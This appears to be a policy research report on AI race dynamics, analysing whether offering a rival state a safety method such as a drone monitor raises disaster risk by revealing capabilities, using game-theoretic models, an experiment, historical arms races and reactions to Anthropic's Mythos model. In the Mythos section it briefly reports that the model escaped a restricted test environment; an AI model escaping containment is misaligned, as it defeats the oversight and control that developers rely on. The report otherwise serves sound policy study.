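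If the hostile laggard catches up to level 2, it can field an equally powerful system with a 1% risk, so the danger falls. Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is reasonably effective, a close race is safer than one with a gap. When enmity is moderate, a close race is more dangerous than one with a gap, because the laggard holds back until it draws level and then both states field their systems. The race is often safest when the laggard has almost no chance of winning and gives up. People may behave similarly, since *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' choices depended partly on whether they were ahead or behind.

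In the model in Stafford and colleagues' draft, both states always know where they stand, so it compares large gaps with small ones and does not directly test the effects of secrecy. Still, it makes it harder to assume that news of a large lead will calm a rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laggard that learns it is far behind stops being a threat, but in the draft's model, a hostile laggard with a workable drone might deploy it immediately.

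The difference comes mainly from how a race ends. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a known lead can use it to take more care over safety and still win every time, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model either state can finish first in any round. Military AI seems closer to the second model, because a navy can deploy a mediocre autonomous drone at any time. But doing so doesn't win a lasting strategic advantage, so the gamble may be less tempting than it is in the model.

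### Races in which rivals can react

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its level of safety once, so neither can slow down in response to the other slowing down. Two recent models allow this response, which makes information useful for checking whether a rival has slowed down as well as for judging how capable it is.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a fixed speed. Each of two firms can develop AI at any speed from a complete pause to a maximum that is faster than safety research. Suppose safety research moves at half that maximum, and each firm sees the other's progress six months late. If one firm secretly develops AI at full speed for those six months while the other keeps level with safety research, the first firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond.

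Shorter delays help only when the danger is in a middle range. If the danger is low enough, the firms race however well they can see each other, and if it is high enough, they can hold back even with long delays. Even in the middle range, a short delay doesn't guarantee restraint, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium, where neither gains by slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* gives an example in which more transparency first does harm and then good. Each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Suppose the model's unit of time is a year. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, two rational firms can agree to stop at once, although they may also race forever. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to wait to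 see whether the other really stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow.

The information in that model is about whether a rival has stopped, not how capable it is. An offer of a drone monitor would reveal little about either side's future pace. It resembles the one-off disclosure that Armstrong and colleagues studied, whereas regular meetings between engineers could let each state notice that the other had sped up. The same transfer of safety methods might therefore be more dangerous as a single gift than as part of a long exchange.

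Other recent models mostly deal with different questions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of firms and their resources affect the balance between speed and safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a contest formula much like Emery-Xu and colleagues' but takes the front-runner's lead as given. None seems to repeat the comparison between private and public information, so the 2023 results are still the best available on that point.

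The models also differ on the more basic question of whether greater danger makes competitors more careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it does. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that in a race where the winner takes nearly everything, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational competitors deploy. In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

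### When only the recipient learns

Armstrong and Emery-Xu compare a world in which neither side knows its rival's capability with one in which both sides learn it at the same time. An offer of safety methods is more one-sided, because it tells the recipient something about the giver, but the giver learns little about the recipient until it replies, and perhaps not much then.

The rules of Armstrong and colleagues are simple enough to calculate a one-sided case, again with μ = 2 and *e* = 1. Suppose the giver has capability 1.2 and has chosen safety 0.6, so its score is 0.6. The offer reveals the giver's capability, and from that the recipient can work out its safety and score.

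- A recipient at 1.0 can now overtake by choosing a safety just below 0.4. The disaster risk rises from 40% to 60%.
- A recipient at 0.4 can't reach a score of 0.6 even with no safety at all. The giver wins as before, and the risk stays at 40%.

If both sides had known the capabilities, the risk in the second race would have fallen to 20%, because the giver would have seen that it had room to be more careful. Here the giver doesn't know how far ahead it is, so it takes no extra care. The recipient's knowledge therefore raises the risk when the race is close but doesn't lower it when the gap is large.

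Across all races in which the giver is ahead, the average disaster risk is 50% if only the recipient learns the giver's capability, 41.7% if both sides learn, and 33.3% if neither does. A giver that expected the recipient to react this way, but had to choose its safety first, would do no better by choosing differently.

If the giver is behind, however, the average risk falls to 16.7%, because a recipient that discovers it is well ahead can use more of its lead for safety. On these assumptions, revealing weakness lowers the risk, while revealing strength is worse than complete openness. If the giver is equally likely to be ahead or behind, the two effects cancel and the risk is 33.3%, the same as with private information.

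These figures assume full enmity and unlimited decisiveness, when a recipient has the most reason to gamble. With lower enmity, it would less often overtake a giver with the same safety, because losing would matter less to it. The figures also assume that the recipient learns the giver's capability exactly. An actual offer would only shift the recipient's estimate, say from a 30% to a 68% chance that the giver is far ahead, and a recipient that is still unsure would have less reason to change its plans.

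These models are also limited because they assume what states know about each other's capabilities, rather than letting states influence it. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying states that choose to disclose their capabilities or to spy on each other. A state that can choose will tend not to disclose its capabilities when doing so would hurt it, so actual offers of safety methods are not a random sample.

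Capability is also fixed in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, so a state that learns it is behind can only cut safety or accept that it will probably lose. A real government can also spend more money. If an offer persuades the recipient's parliament to double the drone budget, the recipient might catch up without skipping any tests, or it might hire so many new engineers that its testers can't keep up.

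## How do real competitors behave when they learn where they stand?

Competitors who learn that a rival is close or ahead often speed up. There is much less evidence that they also cut back on safety, and little evidence that learning of a wide gap calms them. The evidence comes from one experiment, a few arms and space races of the last century, and the reactions to an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

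### An experiment with a visible scoreboard

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a technology race for money. They recruited players online, paired them at random and asked each to run a company competing with the other's. In all, 340 people finished.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. If both chose Safe, they also earned 1 point each that round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level split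 them.

But the winner could suffer a setback and lose every point from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine and won had a 40% chance of losing those points.

In the race models' terms, this game was a decisive race with high enmity. Even the smallest lead guaranteed a win, and a loser kept only about 5 to 17 points from nine rounds, so losing was nearly as bad as a setback. But a setback hurt only the winner, so the game had no disaster that harmed both sides.

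Players took a lot of risk. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that the 90% group would play more safely than the 60% group, but it didn't. Players' taste for gambling, measured beforehand, didn't predict how they raced either. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so the findings that gave the article its title are exploratory, and a new experiment would have to confirm them.

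Players responded most clearly to the rival's last move. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe 45% of the time would then choose it about 66% of the time.

The effect of position is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two full regressions and not significant in the other. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated odds of choosing it again rose with their lead. Players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, so the leaders were disproportionately people who liked choosing Unsafe, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their position from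 that of their temperament.

We can learn even less from the experiment about the effect of seeing a rival's position, because Fernández Domingos and Han never varied what players could see. Every player saw the rival's last choice, points, accumulated risk and progress throughout. To test whether this information affected behavior, they would have had to hide it from some pairs. The players also started with equal capability, so the information showed only what each had chosen, whereas an offer of a drone monitor may reveal a difference in capability.

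The players reacted strongly to their rival's last move. If states do the same, offering a safety method could still make a rival more careful, because the offer is partly evidence that the giver is taking care.

In earlier contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han also review, people often took more risk when it could improve their rank, when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took most of the prize. The effect varied with their standing, their gender and whether they had won before. This suggests that a laggard that learns it is far behind may gamble rather than give up. But a state that fields an unsafe weapon may suffer the accident itself, whereas a player in an experiment risks a few pounds.

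### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races, which they sort by the size of the gap and whether the rivals knew about it. Their example of a large gap that the rivals did not know about is the missile gap. Khrushchev's boasts and US Air Force estimates persuaded Washington that it was far behind, and it built missiles faster. Their account does not show that it built them less safely. Mass-producing missiles is also not quite the kind of race they model, since they distinguish races for a new technology from competitions to stockpile existing weapons.

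Events after 1961 fit the theory less well. The United States multiplied its long-range missiles by about 25 in the four years after it discovered its wide lead, although under the theory such a discovery should lead a country to relax. The Soviet Union didn't give up either, even though an American official had publicly announced that it was behind. In 1962 it secretly shipped shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think it was partly trying to make up for its lack of long-range ones. The crisis that followed brought both countries close to nuclear war.

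Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik, the first satellite, as their example of a small gap that became public. The Soviet Union launched it in October 1957. Each side already knew the other had a satellite programme, but the US government had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Dwight Eisenhower made speed a priority only after the launch. An American attempt failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958. From 1964 to 1966, the United States spent over 4% of its federal budget on its space agency, NASA.

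This is good evidence that news of a close rival speeds up a race, but weak evidence about safety. Haste may have caused the December failure, though early rockets often failed anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to show that space races are dangerous, but that happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended. The spending also fits their model poorly, since a state in the model can go faster only by giving up safety. Sputnik and the missile gap aren't independent cases either, because a modified long-range missile carried Sputnik into orbit in the same month that Khrushchev boasted about his missile factories.

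South Africa is supposed to show the opposite case, a small gap that stayed hidden. It began work on nuclear weapons in 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. (The first was a fission bomb, which is simpler than the thermonuclear weapon Emery-Xu and colleagues call it.) When South Africa refused international inspections, the United States became suspicious and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it, but no rival started a bomb programme in response.

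Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the secrecy with preventing a race, but it is hard to see who would have raced South Africa. The superpowers were far ahead, with thousands of nuclear weapons each, and none of South Africa's neighbours was close to building a bomb. The case also doesn't show whether South Africa cut back on safety.

There is better evidence that scientists cut safety when they feared a German bomb during the war. Around 1940, American scientists started to press ahead without checking some necessary calculations. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was improbable, but Teller and others kept worrying until after the first test, in July 1945.

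Washington didn't know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Albert Einstein said later that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. This suggests that early news of a wide gap could have made the race safer. But the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note, citing Daniel Ellsberg, that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Perhaps a project that cost 0.4% of American GDP in 1944 was by then hard to slow down for any reason.

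Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as their example of a wide gap that everyone knows about. Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but have not tried to catch up with the nuclear powers. The treaty also gives them access to civilian nuclear technology, and they would risk harsh retaliation if they built a bomb, so knowing about the gap may not be what holds them back. North Korea could see the same gap and built a bomb anyway, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to high enmity.

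### Reactions to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. The model had discovered a 16-year-old flaw in the media software FFmpeg and had escaped from a restricted test environment. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave selected companies a limited version for defensive work under a scheme called Project Glasswing, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Fortune (2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries eventually got access.

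The scheme did not include Chinese companies, so they learned about Anthropic's capability without receiving what it shared with participants. The Chinese technology account Cyber Zen Heart similarly observed that Anthropic wouldn't let people use its strongest model but told them exactly how strong it was.

Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC took the announcement as a sign of a wide gap. They warned that Glasswing could widen the American lead in finding unknown flaws, and that the lead would be hard to close soon. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laggard that far behind stops competing. But in June the Chinese security firm 360 said it had built a domestic counterpart to Mythos (AsiaOne, *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called Mythos a "cyber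 nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. 360 sells protection against hackers, so it has an interest in describing the threat this way.

The same month, a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai predicted that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. By late September, less than six months after Anthropic's original announcement, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3 had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). But Z.ai was already building better models for commercial reasons, so it might have reached that level just as fast if Anthropic had kept quiet.

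The evidence on safety is mixed. Two strong Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out in June and July without visible close government scrutiny, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3 and at first gave it only to trusted partners. This resembled Anthropic's approach, so a laggard may have copied some of the leader's caution along with its ambitions. Anthropic found the model's safeguards weak, but it competes with Z.ai. Even if Anthropic is right, weak safeguards don't show that Z.ai skipped precautions it would otherwise have taken.

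The Chinese government became more alarmed but not obviously more reckless. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reports that officials discussed a list of countermeasures and asked why Anthropic had denied China access. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyberattacks (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). But regulators had also considered restricting foreigners' access to China's best models, and Xi had called in July for early warning of AI risks and continued human control. It is hard to tell from outside whether restricting access is a safety measure or a way to keep an advantage.

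In the United States, Mythos led the White House to set up what ChinaTalk describes as a de facto licensing regime for the most advanced models. In June, the government used export rules to bar Anthropic from offering certain models to foreigners, and the company suspended them for everyone. GLM-5.2 suggested that same month that China was catching up, but the Trump administration was still debating how to release two new Anthropic models safely, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

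In May, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported that both governments were also testing how well frontier models could attack computer systems. The two states still held talks, and China tried to learn more about Mythos through an unofficial channel. telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model* reported that a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access at a closed meeting in Singapore, and Anthropic refused. American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, which alarmed the White House.

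For people who build AI, the pressure to race doesn't seem to depend on knowing the exact gap. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, wrote in a September post that other companies' models would advance even if he slowed down, so he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu also wanted to keep the most advanced AI out of Anthropic's sole control, which is close to enmity as defined in the theoretical models of the race.

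### Close races and wide gaps

Learning that a race is close could raise risk by making competitors move faster or take less care over safety. The evidence is moderate for the first effect and weak for the second. After Sputnik, the US government hurried to catch up, mainly by spending more money. More spending could still be dangerous if testing fell behind, but none of these cases documents that. The clearest examples of skipped checks come from the Manhattan Project, whose scientists didn't know whether Germany was close to a bomb.

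The claim that revealing a wide gap lowers risk assumes that both the leader and the laggard will take fewer risks, and the evidence is weaker for the laggard. Players with a lead in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were sometimes more careful, though the United States kept adding missiles after it discovered its lead in 1961. Among laggards, Argentina and Brazil held back, while North Korea built a bomb and Chinese companies set out to match Mythos. In its Cuban gamble, the Soviet Union seems closer to the frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' draft than to the laggard in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which accepts defeat.

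These revelations were dramatic, and a government could hardly ignore a satellite passing overhead or a model that breaks into software by itself. An offer of a drone monitor would usually reveal less, so the recipient would probably react less strongly, unless the offer was the first sign that such drones existed.

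## When does the signal outweigh the benefit of cheaper safety?

In a decisive race between bitter rivals, a safety method may have to reduce what teams give up for safety by about a quarter to offset the added risk from both sides learning exactly who is ahead. This figure comes from adding a term for that sacrifice to the two-team model of Armstrong and colleagues, so it is an illustration, not an estimate for any real weapon. In some races, openness lowers the risk, so there is nothing to offset. In others, sharing the method makes the race more dangerous even if it reveals nothing.

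### The break-even point

In the original model, each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. Suppose instead that it reduces performance by λ, so that a competitor with capability *c* and safety *s* has performance *c* − λ*s*. A lower λ means a smaller loss of performance for the same level of safety.

Dividing both scores by λ doesn't change which is higher. Each score becomes *c*/λ − *s*, which is the original model with capabilities between 0 and μ/λ. So if each unit of safety lowers both sides' scores by half as much, the effect on the disaster risk is the same as doubling μ.

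In the race with μ = 2, full enmity and private information, the risk is 33.3%. If sharing the drone monitor makes both capabilities public but the monitor is useless, λ stays at 1 and the risk rises to 41.7%. If the monitor works, the risk is λ/2 − λ²/12, which returns to 33.3% when λ is about 0.76. To offset the signal, the monitor must therefore provide the same safety with about 24% less delay, for example by delaying the drone's shot by about 7.6 seconds instead of ten.

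If nobody learned anything from a cut of that size, capabilities would stay private and the risk would fall by almost 14 percentage points, to λ²/3, or 19.5%. The signal cancels that improvement.

The same calculation gives very different answers for other races:

| μ | Enmity | Change in risk from disclosure alone | Cut in the cost of safety needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −13.9 points | None |
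| 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | +4.2 points | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | +8.3 points | 24% |
| 4 | 0.5 | +7.3 points | 62% |
| 4 | 1 | +14.6 points | 66% |

At μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, even a useless monitor would be worth offering, because the disclosure makes the race safer. At μ = 4, the monitor has to remove nearly two-thirds of the cost of safety to be worth offering. Races at μ = 4 were fairly safe while capabilities were private, so disclosure could add more risk and cheaper safety could remove less.

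It is hard to say which row describes military AI. A defence ministry might know how many seconds a monitor saves, but not how much those seconds matter compared with a better radar or a larger fleet.

### When the giver already has the method

The break-even figure assumes that safety becomes cheaper for both sides at the same time. But if the giver already flies its drones with the monitor, the gift makes safety cheaper only for the recipient, which can make the race more dangerous.

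Suppose capabilities are public, the giver leads by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. Let λL be the leader's cost of safety and λR its rival's. In the original model, the leader chooses the highest safety that doesn't tempt its rival to overtake, as Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also explain. The same reasoning works when the two costs differ:

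1. A leader with safety *s* gives up λL × *s* in performance. The rival starts behind by the gap, so it can give up λL × *s* − gap and still draw level.
2. With that much performance to spare, the rival can afford a safety of (λL × *s* − gap)/λR. This is also its expected payoff if it wins.
3. If the rival stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*.
4. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = gap/(λL − (1 − *e*)λR), so this is the leader's safety, up to a maximum of 1.

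If neither side has the monitor, both costs are 1 and the leader's safety is 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. If only the leader has it, the leader's cost falls to 0.8 and its safety rises to 0.67, which cuts the risk to 33%. If the leader then shares the monitor, the rival's cost also falls to 0.8 and the leader's safety drops to 0.5, which raises the risk to 50%.

The risk rises because the shared methods make the rival a stronger competitor. When the leader's safety is 0.67, the rival can give up 0.33 of performance and still draw level. With its old methods, the rival gets a safety of 0.33 in return, the same as it expects from staying behind. With the shared methods it gets 0.42, so it would rather overtake, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay in front.

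The recipient's payoff also falls, from 0.33 to 0.25, because it expects half the leader's safety. It would do better if it could convince the leader that it would never use the monitor, but the leader has no reason to believe such a promise.

The effect disappears when the gap is 0.4 or more, because the leader can reach total safety with or without the gift. It also disappears at full enmity. A rival that gains nothing by staying behind will overtake whenever it can, however little safety it would have, so the leader's safety is simply gap/λL. In that case the gift neither helps nor harms, and a leader that already has the monitor gets no benefit to offset the signal. The 24% break-even applies only to a method that is new to both sides.

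A laggard with a good safety method is better placed to share it. If the giver is behind by 0.2 and already has the monitor, sharing it raises the leading recipient's safety from 0.33 to 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in their forum summary, also suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader in races where the loser can also cause a disaster.

Help that also improves performance raises a similar question about which side should get it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Making computing power cheaper for one competitor often reduces overall safety at first. A large enough subsidy increases it, because the subsidised competitor gets far enough ahead to be careful.

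When only the winner can cause a disaster, a moderate subsidy usually improves safety more if it goes to the side that is better at producing performance. If the trade-off is steep, it may be best to subsidise nobody. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them. A subsidy is less targeted than a monitor, but the two become more alike if the recipient can use the monitor to improve its drones' performance.

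The two-team model also leaves out accidents caused by the loser. A monitor can stop the recipient's drones from firing at a coastguard ship, and preventing such an accident may be worth more than the safety the giver sacrifices to stay ahead.

### When rivals spend cheaper safety on speed

In the break-even calculation, neither side uses the monitor to go faster. With private information and full enmity, a competitor with capability 1.2 gives up 0.6 of performance for safety, however much performance each unit of safety requires. This yields a safety of 0.6 if each unit requires 1 of performance, and 0.79 if each requires 0.76. The whole saving goes into safety because the model assumes that every unit of safety requires the same amount of performance, which biases the calculation in favor of sharing.

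Real competitors may use some of the resources they save on safety to develop AI faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and others in which competitors do this. The announcement opens with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government, but years later the systems in use are as risky as ever.

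The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Seat belts and bicycle helmets usually keep most of their benefit despite it. In a race, each side is also trying to outdo a rival, which can eliminate the benefit. In the model, total risk can even rise, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

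Risk compensation stops when competitors reach a performance boundary, where going faster is impractical. If the recipient's drones already fire as soon as their radar finds a target, a monitor can't make them fire sooner, so all of its benefit goes into safety. If the recipient has been holding its drones back out of caution, it can use some of that benefit to fire sooner. A small safety improvement is therefore more useful to a reckless recipient than to a fairly careful one.

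The draft by Stafford and colleagues finds that safer technology can raise the total risk because states choose which version to field. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a step ahead. Each state's most powerful version has some chance of causing a disaster every time the state fields it, and the leader also has a weaker version with a 5% chance. If the powerful version's chance is above about 20%, both states can hold off in equilibrium, fielding the weaker version if they draw level. If it is below about 17%, both field the powerful version immediately.

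In the model, if a safety method cuts the danger of the powerful version from 21% to 16%, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Even if the method made the powerful version almost as safe as the weaker one, the chance would still be about 5%.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to robotic weapons that act without a human operator. Major powers have held back from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, but a partial improvement in safety could persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough to use. The draft suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share a method until it greatly improves safety, or work on the safety of a less powerful version that states might choose instead.

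At high enmity, states are more likely to have already deployed their most dangerous systems, so making those systems safer is more likely to reduce the total risk. But revealing capabilities through the offer also does the most harm at high enmity. In the two-team model, the second effect is slightly larger at μ = 2, where raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the break-even cut from 20% to 24%. The model leaves out risk compensation, though, so it misses part of the advantage of helping a bitter rival.

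The kind of help also matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where greater danger makes firms more careful, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but that lowering the chance of disaster once AI has got ahead of safety research makes restraint harder to sustain.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. Suppose also that safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, and that disasters arrive at a constant rate of 0.6 per unit of time once AI is ahead of safety research. Permanent restraint and constant racing are then both equilibria. Speeding up safety research to three-quarters of the top speed removes the racing equilibrium, while lowering the disaster rate to 0.4 instead removes the restraint equilibrium.

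A drone monitor probably resembles the lower disaster rate, since it makes an accident less likely with a drone the navy doesn't fully understand. A better way of testing drones is closer to faster safety research. But in a version of the model where the danger grows steadily with AI's lead over safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI.

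### Weak, one-sided and misread signals

An offer rarely makes capabilities fully public, and a weaker signal is much easier to offset. In the earlier race with μ = 2 and full enmity, the monitor has to cut the cost of safety by 24% to offset full disclosure. If the offer instead has a 50% chance of revealing both capabilities exactly and otherwise reveals nothing, and both sides know which has happened, a cut of about 9% is enough. If the chance of full disclosure is 10%, the required cut falls to just over 1%.

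This treats partial disclosure crudely, because a real offer shifts estimates without making them certain. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain information as a possible refinement but don't model it. Still, this approach suggests that a method with a solid benefit can make up for quite a lot of leakage, especially if the rival had already worked out most of what the offer reveals.

The break-even cut in the cost of safety is larger if the giver is ahead and only the recipient learns something. The average risk is then λ/2, so the monitor has to cut the cost by a third. If the giver is behind, one-sided disclosure lowers the risk, so there is nothing to offset.

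In a race where luck matters, cheaper safety also weakens the incentive to cut safety, because giving up a unit of it gains less performance and so improves the chance of winning by less. The effect is as if the race had become less decisive. For two evenly matched competitors with an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 6, reducing the performance lost per unit of safety by 24% raises the safety they choose from 0.37 to 0.48. In the race Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated, public information was also safer than private information when decisiveness was below about 6, so at those levels the monitor and the signal both reduce the risk.

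Cheaper safety also helps when the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's. With no information, full enmity and μ = 2, cutting the cost of safety by 24% raises the safety both sides choose from 0.5 to 0.65, and halving the cost restores total safety.

A recipient can also misread the offer, and in the two-team model the most dangerous mistake is overestimating the giver. In the earlier example, the giver has capability 1.2 and safety 0.6, the recipient has capability 1.0, and the cost of safety is 1. The risk is 40% if the recipient learns nothing from the offer and 60% if it reads the offer correctly.

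- If the recipient thinks the giver's capability is 1.8, it expects a score of 0.9 and cuts its safety to just below 0.1 to beat it. It wins easily, and the risk is 90%.
- If it thinks the giver's capability is 0.8, it believes that a safety just below 0.6 is enough to win. It loses, and the risk stays at 40%.

A giver that exaggerates its drones' capability to impress the recipient could therefore do more harm than one that tells the truth, unless it exaggerates so much that the recipient gives up. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles are only a partial example, since there is little sign that they made the United States less careful. In the drone example, underestimating the giver is harmless because only the winner can cause a disaster. If both sides fly their drones, an overconfident recipient might take too few precautions or too many, depending on where it thinks it stands in the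 race.

### The giver's interest and the shared interest

Both sides want a lower disaster risk, but the giver also wants to keep its lead. In the two-team model, these aims conflict less often than one might expect. If a leader is certain to win, its expected payoff equals the chance of avoiding a disaster, so its selfish interest and the shared interest are the same. When a leader that already has the monitor gives it to a close rival at an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's payoff falls and the disaster risk rises, so the gift serves neither interest.

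The signal starts to work against the benefit when sharing changes who wins. Suppose again that the giver's capability is 1.2 and the recipient's is 1.0, with full enmity and private information. A new method cuts the penalty that safety imposes on both sides' scores by 40%, and the offer reveals only the giver's capability. The giver can now choose total safety, but its score is still 0.6. The recipient overtakes it by choosing a safety level just below 0.67.

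The disaster risk has fallen from 40% to 33%, so the world as a whole is safer, but the giver's payoff has fallen from 0.6 to 0. A government in that position would probably keep the method to itself, and it could truthfully say that national security required this.

The giver can also gain while the risk rises. If the giver is behind and the recipient's reply reveals the recipient's capability, the giver can use that knowledge to overtake it. The giver's payoff rises from 0 to 0.4 and the risk from 40% to 60% if the capabilities are reversed and safety is no easier to achieve than before. An official who promotes safety talks as a way to learn about the other side's progress may be right that they serve the national interest, but the talks may also make an accident more likely.

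One way to reconcile the two interests is for the rival to offer something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees to stay out of the most dangerous part of the race. They model it on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which exchanges civilian technology for restraint. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

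Sharing knowledge can keep a laggard from racing in cases where payments would not. If the leader promises yearly payments, it has no reason to continue once the laggard is too far behind to race. If it pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a reason to continue.

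Whether both sides will accept a deal depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If small advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard not to compete, provided the laggard is far enough behind. If those advances are valuable and finishing first matters a lot, a deal requires a moderate gap. A laggard that is far behind can't put enough pressure on the leader to share, and one that is very close has too good a chance of winning to give up.

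The deal can work even with some uncertainty about whether each side is complying. But in Stafford and Trager's main model, both sides know how advanced the other is, and they need something like that knowledge to judge what a fair exchange would be. Negotiating the deal could reveal far more than offering a drone monitor would. Stafford and Trager suggest that one way to measure what the leader owes is to have it hand over all its research up to a certain date, which would show the laggard exactly where the leader stood then.

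A drone monitor alone is unlikely to produce much restraint. The deal holds because the laggard can still race, and a leader that wants to keep its lead may also dislike that.

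## Can safety methods be shared in a way that reveals less?

A giver can hide that it made an offer, when it developed the method, or how the method works. If it hides all three, the recipient usually can't build a working version of an advanced method, because its engineers need details and someone who can explain them.

### Seven ways to share less

The simplest design is to share the concept and keep the implementation. The giver's officials explain what a run-time monitor does but hand over no code. This hides most of the content but still reveals the offer and its date. Sharing only the concept worked in the 1962 American speech about coded locks because a combination lock is easy to reinvent. The idea of a run-time monitor is already in the Pentagon's public guidebook, so the recipient would gain nothing from hearing it again. The recipient lacks the settings and the reasons earlier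 versions failed, and would have to discover those with drones that sometimes go wrong.

The giver can help more by agreeing with the recipient on what a monitor must do and letting the recipient build its own. They might agree that the monitor must block a weapon within a tenth of a second once the drone leaves a set area. Each side would then write its own code. Bucknall and colleagues cite cryptographic standards, which countries have worked on together while keeping their own secure implementations. The recipient doesn't have to put foreign code in its drones or show the giver where the code would go. But building and testing take time, and nobody outside can tell whether the result works. The requirement may also reveal something about the giver's capability, since a giver that insists on a tenth of a second probably has drones that act about that fast.

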